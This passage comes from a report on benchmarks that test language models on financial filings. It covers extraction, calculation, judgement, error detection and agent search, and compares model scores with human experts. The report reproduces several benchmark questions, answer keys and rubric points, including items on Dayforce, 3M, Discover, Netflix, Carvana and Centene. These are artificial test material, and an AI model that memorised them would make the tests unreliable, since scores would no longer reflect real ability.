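The clean runs are also a selected group. Of each model's roughly 2,780 runs, only those on questions with points for all three stages could qualify. This excluded the Udemy question, which has no definition line. Models probably reached a clean setup more often on easier questions, so their calculation scores might be lower on the rest.

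The models also reached a clean setup on different questions, so Wang and colleagues compared them on the same questions. The nine models still differed by only about five points. Some calculations are hard for every model, even with the right data. The share of calculation points earned was about 50 points higher on an easy question (90th percentile) than on a hard one (10th percentile).

A question about Dayforce, a software company, suggests why. It asks whether management's adjusted operating profit for 2024 is too high if the analyst regards spending on software development as a real cost. The calculation is one subtraction, in millions of dollars:

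410.5 − 90.1 = 320.4

The question takes one line of arithmetic, but its rubric has 30 lines. The difficulty is knowing whether to subtract the full $90.1 million. Dayforce records this spending as an asset and spreads the cost over later years as amortization. If that amortization had already been deducted from the adjusted profit, subtracting the full spending would count some of the cost twice. The model has to find that management added back $120.0 million of amortization, and that $70.7 million of this was for software. This shows that the adjusted profit has no software cost deducted from it, so subtracting the full amount doesn't count any of the cost twice.

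Models can also lose retrieval points for work they did but didn't show, because the judges mark only the visible steps. This probably affects Gemini 3.1 Pro. It had the fewest clean runs of the nine models, but it gave more correct final answers than Qwen, Kimi or Gemini 3 Flash. In its summary, Rogo says the model often gives confident answers without completing the process.

The best result was 44.3% of final answers correct, but the questions were chosen for their difficulty, so the overall scores are a poor guide to how often models fail on ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues admitted a question only if Rogo's agent and at least one of Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini had got it wrong. They rejected questions that were hard only because they combined many simple lookups.

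Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, working as agents, used up all 50 steps without submitting an answer in about a third of their runs. Models in the top half scored six to nine points lower on questions that draw on 8-Ks, the reports companies file after major events, than on those that draw on 10-Ks. Wang and colleagues attribute this gap to the less standard format of 8-Ks.

Rogo reports that, among the three leading models, GPT-5.5 did best on capital structure and mergers, Sonnet 4.6 on earnings quality and financial statement analysis, and Opus 4.7 on private capital and forecasting. Choosing a model by the type of task and source would have raised the best rubric score by 4.5 points. Rogo has a commercial interest in this result because it presents choosing among models as a way for its customers to save money.

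### One statement or several

A calculation from two statements should be harder than one from a single statement, but there is little direct evidence of how much harder. Islam and colleagues labelled 5,786 FinanceBench questions by whether one statement is enough to answer them, but they don't report scores by this label, and nobody else appears to have done so. The 150 public questions don't include the label, and the full set requires a licence. But many of the public questions name the statements to use, so researchers could label those themselves.

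In BigFinanceBench, 280 of the 928 questions (30%) need several sources, but Wang and colleagues don't report a separate score for them. They report scores by type of document, but a question that needs both a 10-K and an 8-K counts under both, so those scores don't separate multi-source questions from the rest.

Luong and colleagues' difficulty levels offer the closest comparison. Calculating a change over time usually takes two figures from one row, while a complex metric often combines figures from several statements. LlamaIndex, which searches once, did far worse on complex metrics than on changes over time, but LangChain ReAct, which can search again, did not. This suggests that complex metrics are harder mostly because the system has to find a second statement, though the evidence is weak because there were only nine questions about changes over time.

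The compounding formula supports the same conclusion. Amazon's 2017 revenue growth requires two figures from one statement, and Adobe's operating cash flow ratio requires two figures from two statements. Because both require two figures, the formula gives 92% for each at the rates used above. The Adobe question is harder only if the model has to search for the pages or if one of the statements is harder to read. When testers supply both statements, the gap in accuracy should be small.

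### What calculators and code fix

A model that can run code can write a short program with the inputs and the formula instead of doing the arithmetic itself. The computer then returns an exact result, which raises *c* almost to 1. Code also keeps full precision until the end. In the Udemy calculation, rounding every amount to the nearest million along the way would change the answer from 1.74% to 1.71%, which would be wrong under the rubric.

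Even when code does the arithmetic, the model still has to choose the formula, line items and figures. In a successful run on the Udemy question, Claude Opus 4.7 found the press release after two failed attempts to open other pages, then ran a program with 527.2, 0.97 and 25 as inputs. The program would also have run without error if the model had entered 0.93 instead of 0.97.

In *BizBench*, Koncel-Kedziorski, Krumdick and colleagues (2023) had models answer financial questions by writing programs, and separately tested whether the models could extract values and understand financial formulas. They concluded that the main obstacle was the models' limited knowledge of business and finance.

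Every model in BigFinanceBench could run Python, but the best got more than half of its final answers wrong. Rogo reports that models often found the right filings and followed the right logic, then got the final answer wrong because of a small arithmetic or transcription error. A code tool prevents such errors only if the model uses it and copies the result correctly. Gemma 4 31B ended 83% of its runs by writing an answer without calling a tool, and GPT-5.4 Mini did so in 46%.

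## How well do models judge a company from its filing?

Analysts often want to know what a ratio means for the company, as well as its correct value. Suppose a model has calculated that 3M's most liquid assets equal 96% of the bills it must pay within a year. Someone still has to decide whether that is enough, and the filing doesn't contain the answer.

### Three sorts of judgement

Some questions, such as whether 3M's liquidity (its ability to pay bills when they are due) is healthy, require the model to judge a ratio against a standard. The model has to choose that standard, as it does for capital intensity.

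Other questions ask why something changed, like the FinanceBench question about 3M's operating margin in 2022. The answer key attributes a fall of 1.7 percentage points to a lower gross margin and several mostly one-off charges, for earplug litigation, ending PFAS chemical production, leaving Russia and restructuring related to a divestiture. Management states such causes in the filing, so the hard part is listing them all. A response that names only three is accurate but incomplete, and the marker has to decide whether it passes.

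Comparisons between years or companies are harder to dispute when they concern a single ratio. For example, Amcor's quick ratio improved slightly, from 0.67 in fiscal 2022 to 0.69 in fiscal 2023. Comparing what two companies write about their risks is much harder, because they may describe the same risk in different terms or at different lengths.

A question can be worded as if it calls for judgement when a single sentence in the filing answers it. One FinanceBench question is whether 3M maintains a stable trend of dividend distribution, and a sentence in the filing reports the company's 65th consecutive year of dividend increases.

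### One question with more than one defensible answer

FinanceBench also asks whether 3M had a "reasonably healthy liquidity profile" in the second quarter of fiscal 2023, based on its quick ratio. The reference answer is no, because the ratio (current assets minus inventories, divided by current liabilities) was 0.96, slightly below 1.

A careful analyst could answer yes from the same figures. 3M needed another $462 million to reach a ratio of 1, about 4% of its current liabilities, and the standard in the question is only "reasonably" healthy. The ratio also describes a single day. It leaves out the cash 3M's business would bring in over the following months and any unused bank credit.

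Another analyst might be more worried than the answer key suggests. Cash and marketable securities came to $4,314 million, only 39% of current liabilities. The rest of the numerator includes items such as prepaid expenses, which 3M can't use to pay bills. The ratio also leaves out any settlement of the earplug litigation that 3M had not yet recorded as a current liability.

All three answers use correct arithmetic. The human markers in the 2023 study could accept a well-reasoned "Yes", but a model judge that compares the response with a reference answer of "No" would probably reject it. The question is not clear-cut, although Islam and colleagues intended their questions to be.

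The definition of the ratio can matter as much as the standard. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* had models fill in tables of financial measures from full-length statements. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 70.7% of the tables entirely right when the prompt supplied the formulas and 38.2% when it didn't. A table needed about eight values on average and failed if any of them was wrong, so a small difference in one definition could fail the whole table. The expected formulas came from textbooks and accounting standards, and some of the rejected answers may have followed another accepted definition. Either way, a model can get the ratio wrong on a question like 3M's before it starts to judge the company.

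### When the measure does not suit the company

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what a company sells. A bank has no obvious equivalent of that cost, and financial websites calculate its gross margin in different ways. Macrotrends' *JPMorgan Chase Gross Margin 2010-2025* puts the bank's gross margin for 2023 at 66.03%. The implied cost is $81 billion, which is probably the interest JPMorgan paid. The data site Stock Alarm lists gross profit equal to revenue for the same year, a margin of 100%. For 2021 it lists a gross profit larger than revenue, which makes no sense under the usual definition.

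The best response to a question about JPMorgan's gross margin is therefore to say that the measure doesn't fit and suggest another. FinanceBench adds a request to some questions to say so if a measure is not useful. This makes the questions fairer but also gives the model a hint, which an analyst who doesn't know that the measure is unsuitable wouldn't include.

A question without such a hint shows that even the answer key can go wrong. *SECQUE* (Ben Yoash, Brief and colleagues, 2025) asks how Discover Financial Services' 2023 debt-to-equity ratio reflects on its financial stability. Discover takes deposits, so the answer depends on whether they count as debt.

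| What counts as debt ($ millions) | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All liabilities, including deposits | 117,362 ÷ 14,344 = 8.2 | 136,694 ÷ 14,828 = 9.2 |
| Borrowings only | 20,108 ÷ 14,344 = 1.40 | 21,331 ÷ 14,828 = 1.44 |

The key's conclusion, based on the figures in the first row, is that Discover relied more on debt and had become riskier. But deposits account for $17.3 billion of the $19.3 billion increase in liabilities, and borrowings barely rose relative to equity. The conclusion has some basis, because equity fell from 10.9% to 9.8% of total assets, leaving a thinner cushion against losses. However, a ratio of 9.2 is fairly ordinary for a bank, though it would be alarming for a manufacturer, and the key leaves this out. A model that explained the difference would give a better answer than the key but might lose marks for it.

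### Judgement with the right pages supplied

The Discover question is one of 565 in SECQUE, which Ben Yoash and colleagues built at Microsoft. Three specialists in financial analysis wrote the questions about 45 filings from 29 companies, and two other experts reviewed them. The models received the relevant pages, about five per question, so they didn't have to search for them.

| Category | Questions | How the models did |
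|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | 85 | High scores for all models |
| Ratio analysis | 188 | Lower than risk factors; GPT-4o best |
| Comparison and trends | 220 | Very similar to ratio analysis |
| Analyst insights | 72 | Lowest for almost all models; GPT-4o clearly best |

Overall, GPT-4o answered 69% of the questions fully correctly, Llama-3.3-70B 65%, GPT-4o-mini 64%, Qwen2.5-32B 61%, Phi-4 56%, Llama-3.1-8B 48% and Mistral-Nemo 46%. All seven models are from 2024, so the order of the categories is more useful than the scores.

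Not every judgement question is at the bottom of that order. Risk questions need no calculation and were the easiest, probably because the model can answer them by summarising the text it is given. One asks how climate change could affect Coca-Cola, and the answer key includes extreme weather, supply chains and water, which many readers could guess without the filing. Comparison questions can also be simple. One asks for the deposits of Goldman Sachs and Bank of New York Mellon on the same date, and the answer key consists of figures from two balance sheets and their percentage changes.

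The insight questions, such as the one about Discover, combine a calculation with an interpretation. Ben Yoash and colleagues consider them harder, but also warn that the marking may be less reliable because the answers are more nuanced. The difficulty and the marking could both explain the low scores.

GPT-4o marked every answer five times, each time as correct, partly correct or incorrect. To check these marks, Ben Yoash and colleagues asked financial experts to mark 124 answers to questions on which automatic judges had disagreed. When GPT-4o's combined verdict was "correct", the experts agreed about 90% of the time. But GPT-4o marked as correct only 80% of the answers that the experts accepted, so in this sample it rejected good answers more often than it passed bad ones. The researchers fitted the rule for combining the five marks to the same 124 answers, so the combined verdict may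 agree with experts less often on new ones.

### From one passage to several years or companies

Jiang and colleagues tested wider comparisons in Fin-RATE, published in February 2026. It has three tasks with 2,500 questions each:

- In the detail task, the model interprets or calculates something from one passage of one filing.
- In the tracking task, it follows one company over several years, for example to describe how its strategy or risks changed.
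- In the comparison task, it compares companies in the same sector and fiscal year, on their finances or on what they write about risks and operations.

DeepSeek-V3.2 drafted the questions and answers. For the tracking and comparison tasks, it worked from summaries of the filings instead of the full text. Two models then checked each draft, and people reviewed those that passed. In the main test, the 17 models received the passages containing the evidence. Three model judges marked each answer as correct, partial, incorrect or failed (irrelevant or empty). The table shows the share marked correct.

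| Model | One passage | Across years | Across companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 92.4% | 85.9% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 43.0% | 43.5% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.6% | 32.3% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 with web search | 37.6% | 30.5% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.9% | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 23.5% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.2% | 16.0% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.1% | 15.6% | 7.9% |
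| Qwen3-30B | 31.7% | 13.2% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.9% | 11.1% | 4.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 43.5% | 10.2% | 2.4% |
| Fin-R1 | 57.5% | 9.7% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.1% | 8.2% | 3.1% |
| Fino1-14B | 30.7% | 7.1% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 26.4% | 5.7% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.8% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| FinanceConnect-13B | 7.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| TouchstoneGPT-7B | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

The 17 models' average score falls from 28.8% on one passage to 14.4% when tracking one company over time and 10.1% when comparing companies. The abstract swaps the two drops, giving 18.6 for tracking one company and 14.35 for comparing companies. Both figures are percentage points.

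GPT-5, the strongest model overall, gave complete answers about as often when comparing years or companies as when answering about one passage. When it fell short on a comparison, though, it was more likely to have stated something false. The judges marked 15% of its answers about one passage as incorrect, compared with 24% across years and 29% across companies. The share marked partial fell from 41% for one passage to 27% across companies.

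Fin-R1, a small model trained for finance, did best on single passages but got only 3.3% of the company comparisons right. Jiang and colleagues suggest that finance training on single documents teaches models familiar patterns, which they then use to guess missing facts. For some other models, the low scores may have little to do with judgement. The judges classed 61% of DeepSeek-V3's company comparisons as failures, meaning it gave no relevant answer that they could assess.

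The paper gives three examples of wrong answers. One model invented figures for a current ratio (current assets divided by current liabilities) and so reported the opposite trend. Another attributed a different company's improvement to Cadiz, whose cash position had worsened. In the third, the model found the right percentages for two years, 70% and 65%, but swapped them. These errors of reading and attribution resemble the wrong-column errors that small models make when they extract a single figure. Jiang and colleagues also found that models often answered questions about trends by summarizing each year separately.

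Scores were lower still when the models had to rely on retrieval. On samples of 500 questions per task, GPT-5's best results were 26.2% for one passage, 18.8% across years and 10.8% across companies. For 57.6% of the questions about several companies, the search returned no evidence on at least one of them.

### Do models notice when a filing contradicts itself?

An analyst who judges a company also has to notice when its figures don't agree. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tests whether models can do this, using the financial statements of 43 large US companies. Panda changed one figure at a time by 0.5% to 20%. For example, one change made net income on the income statement differ from net income on the cash flow statement. The main test has 62 sets of statements with an error and 43 without. Panda gave 14 models a checklist of relationships to examine.

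| Model | Errors caught | Sound statements flagged as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6; DeepSeek V3.2; GPT-5.2, 5.4 and 5.5; MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% |

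The seven models in the last row reported an error in every set of statements, so their warnings could not distinguish the two groups. Claude Sonnet 4 separated the groups perfectly, although it is older than several of those models, including two from Anthropic.

Panda examined GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms and found that the arithmetic was right in 39. The test's simplified statements left out many line items. For Cisco, GPT-4.1 added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The difference consisted of assets that the test didn't show. The checklist probably encouraged this mistake, because it listed simple sums as if the visible items were complete. With a full 10-K and a different prompt, the models might raise far fewer false alarms.

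The perfect score is also too high, because some of the altered figures had decimals in statements that otherwise used whole millions, which made them easier to spot. When Panda rounded them, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 79% of the errors, still without a false alarm. A simple program that checked 15 accounting rules caught 52% of the errors in the main test, also without a false alarm. For relationships that a rule can express, a program costs less to run and is more predictable than a model.

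He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, tested models on a wider range of errors with FinED-Bench. The benchmark has 973 documents, mostly in Chinese, with 4,123 errors that GPT-4o inserted and experts checked. The documents include research reports, contracts and prospectuses but no balance sheets or income statements. The errors have three levels of difficulty. The easiest are plain impossibilities, such as a date of February 30. The middle level consists of misused financial terms, such as "price-to-book" for "price-to-earnings". The hardest are conflicts between two parts of a document, such as growth of 10.9% in the text and 5.7% in the table.

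The model has to quote the faulty sentence and name the type of error. The scores below are F1, so both missed errors and false alarms lower them.

| Reviewer | General knowledge | Financial knowledge | Financial reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two finance students (100 documents) | 70.2% | 58.6% | 57.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 47.4% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.4% | 41.1% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.6% | 38.6% | 28.0% |

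The models did worst on errors that they could find only by connecting separate parts of a document. GPT-4o found 57% of these errors, but only 28% of its warnings about them were right. For numbers that differ between sections, only 9% of its warnings were right. Some of the warnings counted as wrong pointed to a real error but gave it the wrong type, so the true rate of false alarms is lower. Still, as in Panda's test, a person would have to check and dismiss many warnings.

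Step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen3-14B's score on conflicting passages from 16.6% to 29.1%. On an English set of 56 documents, GPT-5 scored 53.4% across all three levels and found half of the errors. Models scored lower on longer documents. The best score was about 60% on short industry reports and under 10% on bond prospectuses, the longest documents.

A model can be better at writing analysis than at spotting errors. *FinReasoning* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the two skills separately with Chinese financial reports and market data. Finance-trained models such as Fin-R1 wrote moderately good analysis but were poor at finding and correcting errors. Fin-R1 showed the same weakness in a test by He and colleagues, where it scored 3.2% overall, compared with 9.9% for the general model it was built from. A persuasive paragraph about a company is therefore weak evidence that the model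 has noticed problems in the filing.

### Is judgement the weakest skill?

Several results suggest that models find it harder to judge a company than to extract or calculate figures from its filing. In SECQUE, models scored lowest on insight questions. In the test of DANA, LangChain ReAct scored 88% on complex metrics and 60% when it also had to judge the result. The best system in *Climate Finance Bench* did worse on logical reasoning than on extraction or numerical reasoning. In Fin-RATE, human experts scored 83% to 92%, far above the models, which also makes it unlikely that most of its questions are too vague to answer.

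None of these results isolates judgement. In SECQUE, an insight question usually includes a calculation, so a wrong answer may come from an error in the calculation. The drop in the DANA test is based on ten questions, and FinanceBench's public sample has few more that are relevant. Among the 141 questions that Nguyen and colleagues sorted, nine ask for a judgement on a calculated measure and two ask for the cause of a change. Fin-RATE mostly shows the effect of adding passages, years and companies. Its detail task also asks for interpretation, so the drop from that task to the others can't measure judgement alone.

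Alternatively, the scores may be too hard to interpret to support any ranking. Debatable answer keys, including some that treat an opinion as fact, would make models look worse than they are. The 3M and Discover questions have such keys, but it is unclear how common they are. Strict marking also makes models look worse. DeepSeek-V3.2 drafted Fin-RATE's answer key, yet the judges marked only 20% of its answers about single passages as correct and 63% as partial. This suggests that much of the test measures whether a response includes the same points as the key.

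General knowledge can instead raise a model's score, because the model can get credit for a judgement it didn't base on the filing. This could happen with the Coca-Cola question and with FinanceBench's questions about a company's industry. It may also partly explain why risk questions were the easiest in SECQUE.

Fluent prose could also raise scores if judges rewarded it, but there is less evidence for this. SECQUE's judge rejected good answers more often than it passed bad ones. When Ben Yoash and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, the average response grew from 283 to 437 tokens, and most models' scores fell slightly. Judges do have other biases, and *FinReasoning* found that they mildly favored models from their own family.

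Most models do worse when a judgement depends on several documents, and many fail to distinguish a real inconsistency from a missing line item. But the evidence doesn't establish that models are worse at logical reasoning than at extraction or numerical reasoning. It also leaves open whether they are bad at applying a standard to a correct ratio. A test could settle this by giving the model 3M's quick ratio of 0.96 and asking for a verdict, once with an explicit standard and once without. If accuracy were high with the standard and low without it, the difficulty would lie in choosing the standard, which experts also disagree about.

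## How well do agents do when they must find the filings themselves?

In most of the tests so far, someone chose the filings, or at least the collection to search. An analyst who uses an agent often supplies only a question, so the agent has to work out which filings it needs, and for which years, and find them on the web. BigFinanceBench tests this with questions selected for their difficulty. The Finance Agent benchmark, from 2025, started with a wider range of questions, including simple lookups.

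### Nine categories of question

Vals AI, a startup that tests language models, built the Finance Agent Benchmark (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025) with a researcher at Stanford. Experts with experience at banks, hedge funds and similar firms wrote its 537 questions, concentrating on documents from 2024 or later so that models were less likely to know the answers from training. A second expert checked each question and its calculations.

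| Category | Questions | Example | Nearest kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative retrieval | 102 | Salesforce's revenue in one quarter | Extraction |
| Qualitative retrieval | 97 | Microsoft's products and business model | Extraction |
| Complex retrieval | 29 | Viking Therapeutics' latest capital raise | Extraction, often from several documents |
| Numerical reasoning | 83 | Share of Amazon's revenue from cloud computing | Numerical |
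| Beat or miss | 69 | Lam Research's revenue against management's forecasts | Numerical |
| Adjustments | 43 | Lemonade's adjusted EBITDA for 2024 | Numerical, with accounting choices |
| Financial modeling | 47 | How much Amazon could spend on acquisitions | Numerical, with assumptions |
| Trends | 33 | The region where Airbnb's revenue grew most | Numerical or logical |
| Market analysis | 34 | Revenue growth at five large technology companies | Numerical or logical |

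Bigeard and colleagues don't sort the questions into extraction, numerical reasoning and logical reasoning, so the last column matches their categories to these only roughly. By this count, 42% of the questions are extraction, 45% are numerical reasoning and at most 12% are logical reasoning. Even the examples for the two categories counted as logical reasoning can be answered by comparing figures. An overall score therefore reflects extraction and numerical reasoning much more than logical reasoning.

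### How an agent gets from a question to a figure

In the 2025 version, the agent had four tools: Google search, a search of EDGAR (the SEC's public database of filings), a page reader and a retrieval tool. The EDGAR search returns details of each filing but not its text, so the agent has to open the filing with the page reader, which saves the text outside the prompt. The retrieval tool then sends all or part of that text to the same model with a question. This lets the agent work with filings that would not fit in its prompt.

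One question, which Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* works through, is how much the number of shares that Netflix bought back changed from the fourth quarter of 2023 to the fourth quarter of 2024. The 10-K for each year has a table of purchases in October, November and December. The agent has to find both filings, locate the table in each and add up the months:

1,165,827 ÷ 5,477,608 − 1 = −78.7%

The arithmetic is trivial, and most of the expert's seven steps consist of finding the filings and the right table in them.

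### How a response is marked

Each expert answer becomes a rubric. GPT-4o drafted the rubrics, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. One question is how the gross profit that Carvana, a used-car dealer, makes on each vehicle changed from 2019 to 2024. The rubric has five points:

1. Gross profit per unit was $2,852 in 2019.
2. It was $7,196 in 2024.
3. It grew by 20.3% a year.
4. Better operating and technology efficiency contributed to the rise.
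5. New products, such as fees on loans to buyers, also contributed.

A model judge checks for each point separately and also checks whether anything in the response contradicts the expert's answer. For example, a response that gives all five points required by the rubric would still fail if it added that profit per vehicle fell in 2024 and this contradicted the expert's answer.

A response has to pass all the checks to count as correct. This is strict. The Carvana question doesn't ask for reasons, so a model that reported both figures and the growth rate would have answered it as worded but still failed the last two checks. The agents also had to list their sources, but Bigeard and colleagues did not check whether those sources were accurate.

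### Scores in 2025

OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the 22 models at 46.8%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning at 45.9%. These scores are averages over the nine categories, weighted equally. By share of all questions answered correctly, Claude led with 52.0% and o3 had 51.4%, so the paper's statement that no model passed 50% is true only of the category average.

All 22 models scored higher on the plain measure, which gives more weight to the large categories. The two largest are quantitative and qualitative retrieval, so the higher scores fit the researchers' finding that models handled simple retrieval better than financial modeling or market analysis. They report that finding without a table of scores by category.

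### What changed between versions

The best score has risen with each version of the benchmark, but the test changed each time. The last column below shows how the leading model did on the next version.

| Version | Date of results | Best model | Score | Same model, next version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2025 | o3 | 46.8% | – |
| 1.1 | May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.4% | 51.5% |
| 2 | October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 65.4% | 67.7% |
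| 2.1 | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.5% | – |

Version 1.1 kept the size and categories of the original set. Finance experts recruited by AfterQuery, the company behind FinanceQA, checked the data. Vals AI replaced many relative dates, such as "last three quarters", with absolute ones, changed the search tool, improved the instructions and gave the judge clearer rules on rounding. Some of these changes probably raised scores by removing ambiguity. The two scores may also use different averaging methods. If the 64.4% is the plain share of correct answers, the comparable figure for 2025 is 52.0%, not 46.8%.

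Version 2 was much harder. According to Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2*, it has 927 questions, drops most of the simple retrieval categories, and requires more precise answers. Agents also get a calculator and a tool for share prices. Each rubric marks some points as "dealbreakers", and a response that misses one gets no credit for the question. Otherwise it gets partial credit for the points it meets. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 13 percentage points lower on version 2 than on the previous version, and DeepSeek V4 fell from 60.4% to 44.1%.

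Scores rose again with version 2.1. As of November 19, 2026, Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 69.47%, Gemini 4 Neon at 68.56%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 67.85% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 60.75%. Of the top 38 models, 24 also have a version 2 score, and 23 of those scored higher on version 2.1. The average gain was about 7 points.

Those gains can't come from newer models, because Claude Opus 5.5 itself rose from 58.6% to 67.9%. Its time and cost per question stayed almost the same, which suggests that the questions or the marking became easier for it. Muse Spark Open fell in the ranking from third on version 2 to 28th on version 2.1, although its score barely moved.

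Comparing models on the same version gives better evidence of progress. On version 2, agents improved a great deal in 2026, but not with every release. A February 2026 release of Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.0%, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 31.0% and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 54.1%. But GPT-6 Astra was less than two points ahead of GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 5.5 did no better than Claude Opus 5.

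### Scores by category in 2026

The results for version 2 include the best score in each of its nine new categories. These scores are the closest available evidence on how current models handle different kinds of question when they have to find the filings themselves.

| Category | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings analysis | 84.8% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| General qualitative analysis | 83.4% | Muse Spark 1.3 Max |
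| General quantitative analysis | 81.8% | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| Market analysis | 79.7% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Disclosure analysis | 74.5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Adjustments | 60.5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Comparables | 52.0% | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Precedents | 49.8% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Financial modeling | 34.5% | Muse Spark 1.2 |

The top five categories include some calculation, although Vals AI describes them as retrieval and summarization. General quantitative questions, for example, cover growth rates and debt ratios. The best score on these was almost as high as on general qualitative questions, such as how Walmart, Costco and Target divide their spending between investment, dividends, share purchases and debt. So calculation alone doesn't explain the low scores in other categories.

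The harder categories involve more inputs and more choices. For comparables, the agent values a company by comparing it with similar ones, and it may have to adjust each company's figures for items in the notes. For precedents, it uses past takeovers in the same way. One financial modeling task is a discounted cash flow valuation, which estimates a company's value from forecasts of the cash it will generate. The marking also penalizes long calculations more heavily than short ones, because a missed dealbreaker reduces a question's score to zero.

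These figures slightly overstate how well the models do, since each is the highest of 81 models' scores on a category with about 50 questions. They also can't be compared with the 2025 figures, even for categories with the same name. For example, market analysis used to mean comparing companies' businesses, which the experts rated hard. In version 2 it is mostly about how share prices respond to news and forecasts.

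None of the nine categories tests judgement on its own. A sample question about Centene, a health insurer, combines it with calculation. US rules require insurers to spend at least 80% or 85% of premiums on medical care, depending on the plan, and to pay rebates if they spend less. The question is whether Centene owed a rebate in 2025 or 2020 and, if not, in which year it came closer to owing one.

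| What medical costs are divided by | 2025 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Premium revenue | 91.9% | 86.2% |
| Premium and service revenue | 90.3% | 83.1% |

The first row is right, so Centene as a whole stayed above 85% in both years and came closer to owing a rebate in 2020. A model that used the second row would wrongly conclude that Centene had fallen below 85% in 2020. The law sets the standard for this question, unlike the one about 3M's liquidity, so it is easy to answer once the ratio is correct.

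The response that Vals AI displays passed every check. According to the response, the rules apply to individual plans, and Centene had recorded $294 million payable on some of them at the end of 2025 and $238 million at the end of 2020. The answer "no" is therefore correct only for the company as a whole, even though the benchmark's questions are meant to have a single unambiguous answer.

### What separates strong agents from weak ones

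In the 2025 study, the better agents generally searched more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 12.1 turns per question, where a turn is one round of thinking and using tools. Llama 4 Maverick took 3.5 turns, made only 1.7 tool calls and scored 3.1% on the nine-category average. It sometimes invented documents and tried to extract information from them.

Searching more did not help when the searches failed. GPT-4o Mini made 24.8 tool calls per question, the most of any model, but scored 10.8%. It had by far the highest rate of failed calls and often repeated the same EDGAR search after an error.

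Bigeard and colleagues compare four agents on a question about RTX, an aerospace and defense company. RTX had taken on contractual obligations through business combinations, and the agents had to report how much of them RTX expected to use up in each year from 2025 to 2029.

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept searching and reading even after successful calls, apparently to verify what it had found.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro took the fewest steps needed and got the right answer.
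- OpenAI's o1 used the right tools in the right order but still got the answer wrong.
- Llama 4 Maverick searched EDGAR and Google, then answered without properly reading any of the results.

Llama's failure is the easiest to explain, because it never read the document that contained the amounts. o1's search was sound, so it must have gone wrong in what it read or how it used what it read. Gemini's success shows that a long search isn't always necessary, although Bigeard and colleagues think its habit of using few tools lowered its accuracy across the whole set.

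A better model may both search more and understand more of what it finds, so the link between exploration and accuracy doesn't prove that telling a weak model to search more would help. In version 2, GPT-5.4 Nano took 34 turns on a discounted cash flow question, nearly three times as many as Claude Opus 4.7. It spent 27 of them doing calculations one at a time, and its results were close to the expected values but not close enough to earn credit. Opus ran many calculations at once and passed most of the checks.

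Most of the strongest agents now use the calculator more than any other tool, while weaker models devote more of their calls to web searches and to questions about documents they have already opened. This is partly because version 2 has more calculations and the 2025 agents had no calculator. But it also suggests that good agents find the right source sooner and have more steps left for working with the figures.

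### Time and cost

Bigeard and colleagues timed the experts as well as the models. The table shows their figures alongside some of the November 2026 results from Vals AI.

| Who answered | Version | Score | Cost per question | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 1.0 | – | $25.66 | 16.8 |
| o3 | 1.0 | 46.8% | $3.79 | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 1.0 | 45.9% | $1.02 | 2.5 |
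| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.1 | 69.5% | $4.83 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 2.1 | 68.6% | $5.85 | 20.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 67.9% | $8.91 | 33.0 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 2.1 | 67.5% | $0.18 | 4.9 |
| Muse Ember | 2.1 | 63.8% | $0.06 | 1.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.1 | 60.8% | $7.98 | 37.6 |

The experts have no score because they wrote the answer key. Their cost covers only the time spent answering, at about $91 an hour. In 2025, o3 was more than five times as fast as the experts and cost about a seventh as much, but it got nearly half of the questions wrong. Dividing its cost by its plain accuracy gives about $7.40 per correct answer, which leaves out the cost of having an analyst find the wrong answers.

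The fastest agents still answer within a few minutes, but several of the best now take longer than the experts did in 2025. Version 2 has different questions, written to require the depth of a second- or third-year investment banking analyst, so experts would probably take longer on them too.

Price is a poor guide to accuracy. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored two points lower than Claude Fable 5.2 at about a twenty-seventh of the cost. Meta's Muse Ember scored higher than GPT-6.2 Astra at less than a hundredth of the cost. In 2025, the leading scores were uncertain by about 2 points either way. If that is still roughly true, the order of the top eight models on version 2.1 means little, because only 2.3 points separate them.

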